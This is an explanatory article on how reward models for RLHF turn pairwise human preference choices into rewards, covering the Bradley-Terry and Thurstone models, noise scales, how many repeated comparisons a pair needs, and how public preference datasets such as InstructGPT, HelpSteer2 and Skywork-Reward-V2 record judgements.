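# Estimating preference strength and choice probabilities from preference data for reward modelling

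## Choice probabilities, preference strength and reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward (or utility), which is higher for better responses. Developers use reward models to train language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

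Rewards are numbers, but the human judgements used to estimate them are mostly choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a rater who may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be sure which of two responses is better. Developers therefore collect choices and use a statistical model to turn them into numbers. The model links two quantities that are easy to confuse. The choice probability is the chance that one response is chosen over another when the comparison is repeated, either with the same person or with a new member of a stated population. The preference strength is how much better one response is than the other, expressed as a difference in reward.

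### From a choice to a trained model

A labeler reads a prompt and two responses, then picks one of the responses. The resulting preference record consists of the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. It does not show whether the labeler chose easily or was nearly indifferent.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used records of this kind to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second film clips and chose the better clip in each pair. Contractors could also call two clips equal, which the researchers recorded as half a win for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers excluded the pair from the database. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied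 the method to the language model GPT-3, with about 40 contractors. To save time, they had each contractor rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 different pairs, each judged only once.

To get from records to rewards, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives as the basis of the most common training objective. The model is much older than machine learning. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, whose word for the underlying quantity was *Spielstärken*, playing strengths; Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the model sets

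$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Solving for the rewards gives

$$r(A)-r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

with $p$ the choice probability. The right-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Some values:

| Reward gap | Odds that A wins | Choice probability |
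|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |

Each one-unit increase in the reward gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7. But the probability soon approaches 1, so widening the gap from 3 to 6 raises it by less than five percentage points.

Training looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss, the quantity that training lowers, as

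$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

an average over all records. A single record adds 0.31 to the sum if the reward model puts the winner 1 ahead of the loser, 0.05 if it puts the winner 3 ahead, and 1.31 if it puts the winner 1 behind. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) implements it in one line of code.

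Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize its average reward from the finished reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Because the algorithm averages rewards, their size matters as well as their order. For example, a change that gains 3 on one prompt and loses 1 on each of two others raises the average.

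### What the numbers mean

A single record gives only ordinal information, the order of two responses. Cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) explain in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* how demanding this is. If one improvement has a gap of 5 and another a gap of 1, the larger must be worth exactly five of the smaller. Reward models learn from individually ordinal records, using choice probabilities to produce numbers that the reinforcement-learning step treats as cardinal.

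Adding any constant $c(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to a prompt $x$ leaves every choice probability unchanged, because the constant cancels in the difference. For example, if A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, A wins 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change this, because the gap is still $(2+100)-(1+100)=1$. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the best language model under the penalised objective stays the same. Every candidate model gains the same amount on that prompt, so their ranking does not change. A single reward is therefore meaningless by itself, and since the constant may differ from prompt to prompt, we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero.

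Multiplication is another matter. Doubling all rewards turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and a choice probability of 73% into one of 88%. So choice probabilities do pin down the size of the gaps, but in a peculiar unit. One can picture the appeal of a response on a given occasion as its reward plus a random disturbance, with the more appealing response winning. If the noise scale, the typical size of the disturbance, is $s$, the formula becomes

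$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{s}\right).$$

A utility gap of 1 gives a choice probability of 73% when the noise scale $s=1$, and 95% when $s=1/3$. Choice data can identify only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale. Researchers usually set $s=1$, which absorbs the noise scale into the utilities, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out.

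The shape of the disturbance's distribution also determines the link function, the curve that turns a reward gap into a choice probability. Disturbances from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, produce the logistic link of Bradley-Terry, while normally distributed disturbances produce the normal link of Thurstone's model. The reward gap implied by a choice probability of 95% is 3 times the gap implied by 73% under the logistic link, and about 2.7 times under the normal link. Christiano and colleagues changed the curve differently, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however large the gap, so no clip can have more than a 95% chance of winning a comparison.

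A reward model's probabilities can be judged by their calibration, meaning how well they match observed frequencies. When a calibrated model predicts 70% for a group of pairs, the favoured response wins in about 70% of them. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by sorting held-out comparisons by the difference in score and checking how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. A model trained only on judgements of helpfulness followed the logistic curve very closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. Because this test averages over groups of pairs, it cannot distinguish a hundred pairs on which 70% of people favour the higher-scoring response from a mix of seventy pairs on which everyone favours it and thirty on which everyone favours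 the other.

### One person wavering, or many people disagreeing

Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons. Every labeler might waver, picking A about 73% of the time, or 73% of labelers might always pick A while the rest always pick B. If a new labeler makes each comparison, both situations produce the same records, and Bradley-Terry assigns a reward gap of about 1 in both. Distinguishing them requires asking the same labeler the same question repeatedly. Ten answers from a wavering labeler would split roughly seven to three, while a labeler with a fixed opinion would give the same answer every time.

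A within-person choice probability is the chance that one given person picks A, and an across-people choice probability is the chance that a randomly drawn member of a population picks A. A repeated label, which is another judgement on an already labelled pair, can also be within-person or across people. The formula fits both kinds of choice probability. Sun and colleagues derive it by placing all the randomness in the draw of the annotator. In their derivation, each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias, and a given annotator's answer is certain. They note that the formula also follows from randomness in the comparison itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines the preferred response by the verdict of a randomly sampled human, which is an across-people reading. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference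 Learning* (2024) instead treats the randomness in Bradley-Terry as independent noise in the answers and criticises the model for leaving out lasting differences between people.

The meaning of "strength" depends on whether the gap describes one person's choices or choices across people. Within one person, a large gap means that A's advantage is large compared with that person's own inconsistency. Across people whose opinions are fixed, it means that A's advantage is large compared with the spread of opinion, so the vote is lopsided. A vote can be lopsided even when people's preferences are very mild. For example, if everyone slightly prefers a sentence with the comma in the right place, that version wins every time.

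In practice both kinds of randomness are probably present at once. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user separate utilities and a separate Bradley-Terry model. Suppose seven people in ten prefer B by a utility gap of 1, and the other three prefer A by a gap of 5. The first group picks A 27% of the time and the second 99% of the time, so A wins about 49% of all comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model therefore puts B slightly ahead, even though the average gap is 0.8 in A's favour. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so increasing the minority's gap beyond a few units barely changes how often A wins. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) conclude that even unlimited choices from anonymous labelers cannot identify a population's average preference.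 To define that average, they have to assume that a unit of reward means the same for everyone, which they do by giving all labelers the same noise scale.

A single person's utilities are easier to recover, at least in theory. Gölz and colleagues note that fitting Bradley-Terry to many samples of each comparison for one set of utilities would recover those utilities up to an additive constant. But they also allow that someone who sees the same pair twice may give perfectly correlated answers, in which case asking again would add no information.

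Published agreement rates do not show which kind of randomness dominates, because two labelers can disagree either because their tastes differ or because one of them would have answered differently an hour later. Agreement rates also differ from choice probabilities. The labelers who produced the training data of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were alike and answers were independent, that rate would correspond to a choice probability of roughly 84%. A choice probability of 73% would produce agreement only about 61% of the time ($0.73^2+0.27^2$).

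### One comparison per pair

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that Bradley-Terry rewards capture how much an improvement matters. One of their two reasons would hold even if choice probabilities were known perfectly. Correcting an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice would both win nearly 100% of the time, so they would count as equally important under the model. Whitfill and Slocum assume the preference is the developer's alone, so their choice frequencies are closer to within-person probabilities than to votes.

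Their other reason is that, even if repeated choices could in theory recover cardinal values, real preference datasets "typically contain only a single comparison" between any two responses to a prompt. Sun and colleagues describe the data in the same way and contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes. There, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With only one comparison per pair, the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, so the log-odds are minus or plus infinity. The record is the same whether the choice would have gone that way 51 times in 100 or 99. Reward models trained on such records still return a finite reward gap for every pair, 1 for some and 3 for others.

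## What repeated choices between the same two responses can reveal

Suppose a labeler could compare the same two responses, A and B, any number of times, forgetting each earlier answer. The fraction of comparisons that A wins would approach $p$, the probability that the labeler chooses A. Under Bradley-Terry, A's reward minus B's would then be $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the logistic function is strictly increasing and so two different reward gaps never produce the same probability. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show more generally in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that choice probabilities determine every difference in reward, and therefore the rewards themselves up to an added constant.

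Suppose that, among three responses to one prompt, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, A's reward is then 1 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. Setting C's reward to 0 gives B a reward of 2 and A a reward of 3. These rewards imply that A beats C about 95% of the time, which a labeler can check by comparing A and C repeatedly. If A beat C only 80% of the time, no three rewards could reproduce all three percentages, and Bradley-Terry would be wrong for these responses.

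### Why noise makes strength visible

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) examines which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, so that even unlimited data could not distinguish them. In the paper's setting, an agent moves through a finite environment and collects a reward at every step. A human compares two trajectories, which are sequences of steps, by their total rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$.

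They consider a noisy human, who picks the first trajectory with probability $\sigma(\beta(G_1-G_2))$, and a noiseless one, who always picks the trajectory with the higher total. They call the noisy rule Boltzmann noise. It is the Bradley-Terry model again, with $\beta$ equal to one divided by the noise scale, and they treat $\beta$ as given.

| What the human compares | What unlimited data leave open |
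|---|---|
| Any fragments of trajectories, with Boltzmann noise | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Complete trajectories, with Boltzmann noise | Rewards of unreachable steps; shifts of reward between earlier and later steps that change every total equally |
| Any fragments, without noise | Rewards of impossible steps; the unit; in some environments, any stretching of the rewards that keeps their order and keeps zero at zero |
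| Lotteries over complete trajectories, without noise | Rewards of unreachable steps; shifts that change every total equally; the unit |

Comparisons of fragments determine even the zero point of the reward, because the human may compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. Labelers of text compare complete responses, so their choices leave an added constant undetermined.

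Oddly, a noisy human's choices reveal more than a noiseless human's. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and of losing 10. If the prize is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if the prize is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should decline. In both cases, a noiseless human always prefers the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the agent can't learn whether to gamble from even infinitely many such answers.

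If the human has a noise scale of 10, they pick the safe outcome over the loss 73% of the time. They pick the prize over the safe outcome 75% of the time if the prize is worth 11, and 71% if it is worth 9. We can decide whether to gamble by comparing how often they pick the prize with the 73%. We don't need to know the noise scale or the exact link function, as long as the same increasing function applies to both choices.

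If the better response always wins, repeated choices look the same whether the reward gap is 1 or 50. If noise sometimes lets the worse response win, and does so less often as the gap grows, the rate of these upsets measures the gap. But a labeler who is certain which response is better and presses the wrong button 10% of the time will choose the better one 90% of the time on every pair, so repetition reveals only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal cardinal information.

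The idea is almost a century old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people who compare the same two weights or the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions do not always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate, and he measured the distance between two specimens by how often their impressions change order. In his simplest case the distance is

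$$S_1-S_2=\sqrt{2}\;x_{12},$$

where $x_{12}$ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the observed share, and the unit is the standard deviation of one specimen's fluctuation. A share of 84% gives $x_{12}=1$ and a distance of 1.41. Thurstone meant the law first of all for a single observer. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* he describes the ideal case as several hundred judgements of each pair by that one observer.

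Economists have their own version, going back to Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). One way to get cardinal utilities from random choices without assuming a particular curve is to look for midpoints. Suppose response M beats B exactly as often as A beats M. If a single rising curve turns utility gaps into choice probabilities, the two gaps must be equal, so M lies halfway between A and B. Finding the midpoints between A and M and between M and B divides the scale into quarters, and repeating the process divides it further. This method needs a response at every midpoint, which a handful of model outputs for one prompt won't provide, so reward modelling assumes a curve instead.

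### What the choice of curve does to the ratios

Suppose one response beats its rival 75% of the time and another beats its rival 99% of the time. Under the logistic link, the gaps are 1.10 and 4.60, so the second preference is 4.2 times as strong. Under the normal link, the gaps are 0.67 and 2.33 in that link's own unit, so the ratio is 3.4. The choice of link hardly matters for probabilities closer to 50%. For example, the ratio between a 75% preference and a 60% preference is about 2.7 under both links.

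Assumptions about careless answers matter more. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a choice probability of 94% implies a reward gap of 4.5, compared with 2.8 under plain Bradley-Terry.

There is also a question of what "times as strong" should mean. Sun and colleagues connect Bradley-Terry with the Luce-Shepard choice rule, which they credit to Luce (1959) and Shepard (1957). The rule gives each option a positive weight $u$ and sets

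$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{u(A)}{u(A)+u(B)}.$$

The reward is the logarithm of the weight. A response that wins 75% of the time has 3 times the other response's weight, and one that wins 99% of the time has 99 times the other's weight. If strength is measured by the ratio of weights, the second preference is therefore 33 times as strong as the first. Weights and rewards give the same choice probabilities. Reward modelling uses rewards because reinforcement learning averages them.

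Repeated choices could in principle show which curve is right, but it would take many of them. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The logistic link then predicts that A beats C 90.0% of the time, and the normal link predicts 91.1%. Even if the other two probabilities were known exactly, a labeler would have to compare A with C about 2,800 times before the standard error of the observed share fell to half the difference between these predictions. Thurstone expected that only one shape of distribution would give consistent distances, and he thought that proving this would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. He had no proof, so he made the normal curve part of the definition of his scale.

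Whitfill and Slocum have some evidence against the logistic curve. They asked labelers to put a money value on improvements, and the values were more peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. I would not put much weight on this evidence.

Bradley-Terry requires the noise in repeated choices on one pair to be logistic, but the gaps can have any distribution across pairs. The money values come from thousands of different pairs.

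### When the noise scale varies

A noise scale shared by all choices is harmless because it only sets the unit of preference strength, but a scale that differs between responses, prompts or people causes problems.

In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone imagines judges comparing three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. Judges agree less about B than about A, and less about C than about B, with the standard deviation of their impressions growing by half each time. B is better than A by one standard deviation of the impressions of A, and C is better than B by one standard deviation of the impressions of B, so the second gap is 1.5 times the first. Yet judges choose the better specimen 71% of the time in both comparisons.

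He also describes the reverse case, in which two specimens are equally good but judges find one much harder to assess. Judges prefer the easier one to a clearly worse specimen perhaps 90 or 95% of the time, and the harder one to that same specimen only 70 or 80% of the time. When they compare the two good specimens directly, they choose each equally often. Bradley-Terry rewards cannot fit this pattern, because the even split requires the two to have equal rewards, while their different win rates against the worse specimen require unequal ones.

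If the extra noise belongs to the response, repeated choices can still reveal it. Thurstone counted unknowns and equations and found that four specimens are enough if the fluctuations are uncorrelated and not too unequal, and five if they share one unknown correlation. Observers must judge every pair of specimens often enough to give a reliable proportion. His later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, explains how to estimate the separate dispersions and decide whether to treat them as equal.

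Noise that belongs to the pair is harder to deal with. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers labelers who lack the time or knowledge to see what separates two responses, for instance when one is fluent but subtly misleading. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap in value the labeler would find after taking in all the relevant information, $\beta$ measures attention, and $\eta$ covers tendencies unrelated to the gap, such as a habit of picking the first response. The formula is based on an economic theory in which getting information takes effort, and $\beta$ is larger when it takes less effort. Under this model, an even split can mean either that the two responses have nearly equal value or that the difference between them is large but hard to notice.

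Even unlimited repetition can't separate the reward gap from attention. Suppose $\eta$ is zero and A wins 73% of the time, so $\beta\Delta=1$. A gap of 1 with an attention of 1 explains this, and so does a gap of 10 with an attention of 0.1. Xing proves that any rewards that rank the majority's choice higher in every pair can reproduce the data exactly, given suitable attention levels. If $\eta$ can also vary freely, any rewards can reproduce it. A larger neural network or more data of the same kind doesn't help, because all these combinations give the same choice probabilities.

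Uneven attention can reverse the order of the fitted rewards. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but labelers see the difference between B and C far more clearly than the other differences. A might then beat both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The majority is right in every comparison. But if labelers judge all three pairs equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first.

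Better design can remove some of the unrelated tendencies. If a labeler tends to favor whichever response comes first, swapping the order changes which response benefits, so averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels the effect. Averaging doesn't remove a liking for concise answers, because the labeler favors the concise answer in either position. Xing points out that Bradley-Terry can represent such a liking perfectly and will include it in the reward.

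In the three-response example, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C do not add up to the log-odds of A over C, so choice data can reveal the misfit. Xing looked for such failures in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs among 32 language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds could not be explained by any set of scores. In datasets simulated from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, chance alone produced 2.5% on average and rarely as much as 4.2% ($p=0.008$). The misfit is small, though, and counting ties as half wins weakened the result to $p=0.06$. The votes also combine many prompts and many people, which can cause the same failures without any lapse of attention.

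Differences between people are easier to handle. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each worker $s$ a reliability $\beta_s$ and sets the probability that the worker picks A to $\sigma(\beta_s(r(A)-r(B)))$. A reliability of 1 means Bradley-Terry choices, 0 means random clicking, and −1 means systematically reversed answers. Doubling all rewards and halving all reliabilities leaves every probability unchanged, so the paper fixes the unit by centring the rewards and scaling them to a standard size.

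Because each worker here is equally reliable on every pair, their choices reveal the relative sizes of the differences in reward, but not the unit. Suppose Ana picks A over B 88% of the time and C over D 73% of the time, while Ben's figures are 73% and 62%. Ana's log-odds are 2 and 1, and Ben's are 1 and 0.5, so both sets of answers make the first difference twice the second. The choices cannot show whether Ben is less careful than Ana or cares half as much about both differences. The model of Shejole and colleagues attributes the gap between Ana and Ben to carelessness, because it gives everyone the same rewards.

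Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known and taste played no part. For the same one-step gap, the fitted curves give a 61% chance of a correct choice for the least sensitive person and 94% for the most sensitive, a sixfold difference in log-odds. Judging essays is a very different task from judging bars, so the factor for text could be smaller or larger.

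### Choices that nearly always go the same way

Whitfill and Slocum object that a spelling slip and dangerous medical advice would both lose nearly every time. This objection contains two problems. The first is that "nearly every time" covers a wide range of probabilities. Under Bradley-Terry, a choice probability of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, 99.9% to 6.9 and 99.99% to 9.2. If the spelling correction won 99% of the time and the medical correction 99.99%, Bradley-Terry would make the medical correction twice as important, and enough repeated choices would reveal the difference.

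The other problem would remain even with infinite data, because the medical correction may not win its comparison more often than the spelling correction wins its own. Anyone can easily see a spelling mistake, but a labeler without medical training may sometimes prefer the dangerous answer because it reads better. The spelling correction would then get the larger gap, and collecting more choices would not fix this. Choice probabilities measure how reliably people tell two responses apart, so they indicate importance only if the noise is similar in both cases.

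Thurstone noted that psychological scales rest on comparisons between things that people can barely tell apart, if at all. Large distances then have to be measured by adding up small ones. Suppose four responses lie between A and B, making five steps, and the better response wins 80% of the time at each step. The five gaps of 1.39 add up to 6.9, which corresponds to a direct choice probability of 99.9%. With 100 repetitions per step, or 500 in all, the standard error of the total is about 0.56. Comparing A and B directly would take about 3,300 repetitions to reach the same precision.

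This saving depends on the gaps adding up, the noise staying the same from step to step, and intermediate responses being available. One could write a series of gradually more careless medical answers, but it is hard to find anything between a sentence with one spelling mistake and the same sentence without it.

### A share of the population

Everything so far applies most naturally to repeated choices by one person. When the choices come from different people, converting the choice probability into a preference strength requires further assumptions. The derivation by Sun and colleagues assumes that all the randomness comes from annotators' personal biases. The difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses must also follow the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt and pair. Since each annotator's answer is fixed, unlimited repetition requires an unlimited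 supply of new annotators.

If 70% of annotators pick A, Bradley-Terry gives a utility gap of 0.85, whether their opinions cluster around one value or split into two camps. Under the model's single-peaked distribution of opinion, the typical annotator mildly favours A, by 0.85, about one in twenty favours it by more than 3.8, and 30% favour B. But if 70% strongly want the short answer and 30% strongly want the long one, hardly anyone's own gap is near 0.85. Thurstone recognised this danger when he extended his law from one observer to a group, and he thought the step safe only "if the group is not split in some curious way".

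Requiring the same spread for every pair is just as demanding. People's tastes in answers to a question such as 7 times 8 hardly differ, so a slightly neater layout might win 99% of the time. Tastes differ widely on a political question, so an improvement that most people care about might win only 60% of the time. Bradley-Terry would give the neater layout a gap more than ten times as large as the gap for the political improvement.

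### How many repetitions one pair needs

Real repetition is finite. Suppose A wins $k$ of $m$ independent comparisons, so the observed share is $\hat p=k/m$. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. A small change in $p$ changes the log-odds by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much, because that is the slope of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}.$$

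For a standard error of 0.25, the required number of repetitions is $m=16/(p(1-p))$:

| Choice probability | Reward gap | Repetitions needed | Expected wins for the less popular response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 64 | 32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 100 | 20 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 337 | 17 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1,616 | 16 |

The last column shows the reason for the steep rise. For lopsided pairs, precision depends almost entirely on the number of upsets, and a standard error of 0.25 requires about 16 of them. At a choice probability of 99%, upsets occur once in a hundred comparisons. Thurstone gave a related warning that observed shares of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable and should not get equal weight.

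Just telling two strengths apart also takes many repetitions. The gaps of an 80% pair and a 90% pair differ by 0.81, and each pair needs about 106 repetitions for that difference to be twice its standard error.

Ten repetitions give only an imprecise estimate of preference strength. If A wins 8 of 10, the estimated gap is $\log(8/2)=1.39$ with a standard error of about 0.8. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 2.94, which corresponds to choice probabilities from 46% to 95%, so A could be the worse response or a clear favourite.

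Inattention further increases the number of labels needed. In Xing's model, the information one choice gives about the underlying gap shrinks with the square of attention. Xing derives a minimum number of labels needed to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error. For a gap of 1, this minimum is 4 at full attention ($\beta=1$) and 325 at a tenth of that attention.

All these figures assume independent answers. Suppose ten people judge a pair ten times each and A wins 70 of the 100 comparisons. If everyone has the same chance of choosing A each time, the standard error of A's share is 4.6 percentage points. If each person always gives the same answer, the 100 labels amount to only ten independent answers, and the standard error is 14.5 points. Repeated answers from a single labeler also aren't independent if the labeler remembers the earlier ones.

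Preference strength is also hard to estimate for lopsided pairs. If the true probability of choosing A is 95%, A wins all ten of ten comparisons about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}\approx0.60$). The estimated log-odds are then infinite, and the formula for the standard error doesn't give a usable value. Ten straight wins are rather weak evidence of an extreme preference, because a response with a true choice probability of 74% would still win all ten about one time in twenty.

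A common remedy is to add half a win to each side before taking the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{k+\tfrac12}{m-k+\tfrac12}.$$

Xing uses this correction, which statisticians call the Haldane–Anscombe estimate, for the Chatbot Arena votes. It turns 8 wins in 10 into 1.22 and 10 wins in 10 into 3.04. The estimates are now finite, but for lopsided pairs they are too small on average. With ten repetitions:

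| Choice probability | True gap | Chance that A wins all ten | Average corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 11% | 1.38 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 60% | 2.50 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 90% | 2.93 |

The correction works very well at 80%. The true gaps at 95% and 99% differ by 1.65, but the average estimates differ by only 0.43. Most of these pairs end in ten straight wins, and every pair that does gets an estimate of 3.04, whatever its true gap. When one response wins every time, the estimate depends only on the number of comparisons. A hundred straight wins would give 5.30 and two would give 1.61. With a single comparison, every pair gets an estimate of 1.10 in the winner's favor.

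## What preference datasets record, and why most record one comparison per pair

Even for an evenly matched pair, estimating the reward gap with a standard error of 0.25 takes 64 independent judgements. The datasets developers use to train reward models have one to six human judgements per pair, usually one. In some, only one person judged each pair, while in others several people did and the builders combined their answers into a single label.

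### From film clips to forty million pairs

Christiano and colleagues stored each comparison as two clips and two weights, such as (1, 0) if the contractor chose the first clip. The weights could also have recorded a choice probability, such as (0.7, 0.3) if seven out of ten contractors had chosen the first clip, but each entry held only one contractor's answer. The researchers collected 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

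Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human comparisons to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and released 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Most comparisons went to one labeler each, but about 10 to 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure how often labelers agreed.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank the responses to 33,000 training prompts. Each prompt had four to nine responses, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The judgements in a ranking depend on one another. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A also beats C in the data, although the labeler might have chosen C if shown only those two. Rankings therefore can't show the inconsistencies that would be evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. Because of this dependence,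 the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together.

Other dataset builders collected finer answers or used no direct comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models in 2022, which ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. He adds that almost everyone reduces such answers to a winner and a loser before training. UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, pairs responses that received high automatic ratings with responses that received low ones, so its labels come from separate ratings. Separate ratings can miss a preference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that when two responses had the same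 helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

A few dataset builders have paid for several judgements of every pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two such datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, in *Diverging Preferences*. The builders had published only combined labels, but they supported Zhang and colleagues in releasing the individual judgements. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare messages that an AI agent might send on a user's behalf, some of which leak private information.

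*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent collection, which has 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. The researchers trained their reward models on 26 million of them. People verified a small part of the data. For another part, several language models each judged every pair repeatedly, and the researchers merged all the votes into one label. The vote shares would have given a kind of choice probability, but for the language models rather than for people.

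| Dataset | Year | Pairs | Judgements per pair | Judges | Individual judgements public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film clips (Christiano and colleagues) | 2017 | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | 1, judging by the record format | Contractors, sometimes the researchers | No |
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 2020 | 64,832 | 1 for most pairs | Hired labelers | Yes |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2022 | All pairs from 33,000 ranked prompts | 1 in each ranking | About 40 contractors | No |
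| Chatbot Arena, as counted by Sun and colleagues | 2024 | Over 1.7 million votes | 1 for nearly all pairs of responses | Visitors to the site | In part |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 12,000 rated; 7,118 in the final comparison set | 3 to 5 | Hired annotators | Ratings, since 2025 |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 10,000 | 4 | Human annotators | Since 2025 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu and colleagues) | 2025 | 40 million, of which 26 million kept | Varies; one merged label | Mostly language models | No |
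| PrivacyAlign (Tamber and colleagues) | 2026 | 1,350 | 2 to 6 | 599 people recruited online | Yes |

The table shows how builders collect preference data, but only a controlled experiment could show whether they would have trained better reward models by collecting more comparisons for each of fewer pairs. The table also overrepresents public data. Lambert notes that very few open models are released with their human preference data and collection methods, and that contracts with labelling companies often restrict release. The data behind the leading commercial models may differ.

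### HelpSteer2: from five answers to one score

HelpSteer2 collected several judgements of each pair and could have published the share of annotators who preferred each response, but its procedure lost that information.

Wang and colleagues had Scale AI, a labelling company, send each pair to three to five annotators. An annotator picked one of six answers, from −3 (the first response is much better) through −1 and 1 (slightly better) to 3 (the second response is much better), or declared neither response valid. The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look closely at small differences. They then reduced the valid answers to one score:

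1. Keep the three answers closest to one another.
2. Drop the pair if these three answers span more than two points.
3. Average the three answers and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Drop the pair if the result is 0.

The span limit removed 10% of the pairs, and another 22% had a score of 0. The final set contains 7,118 pairs.

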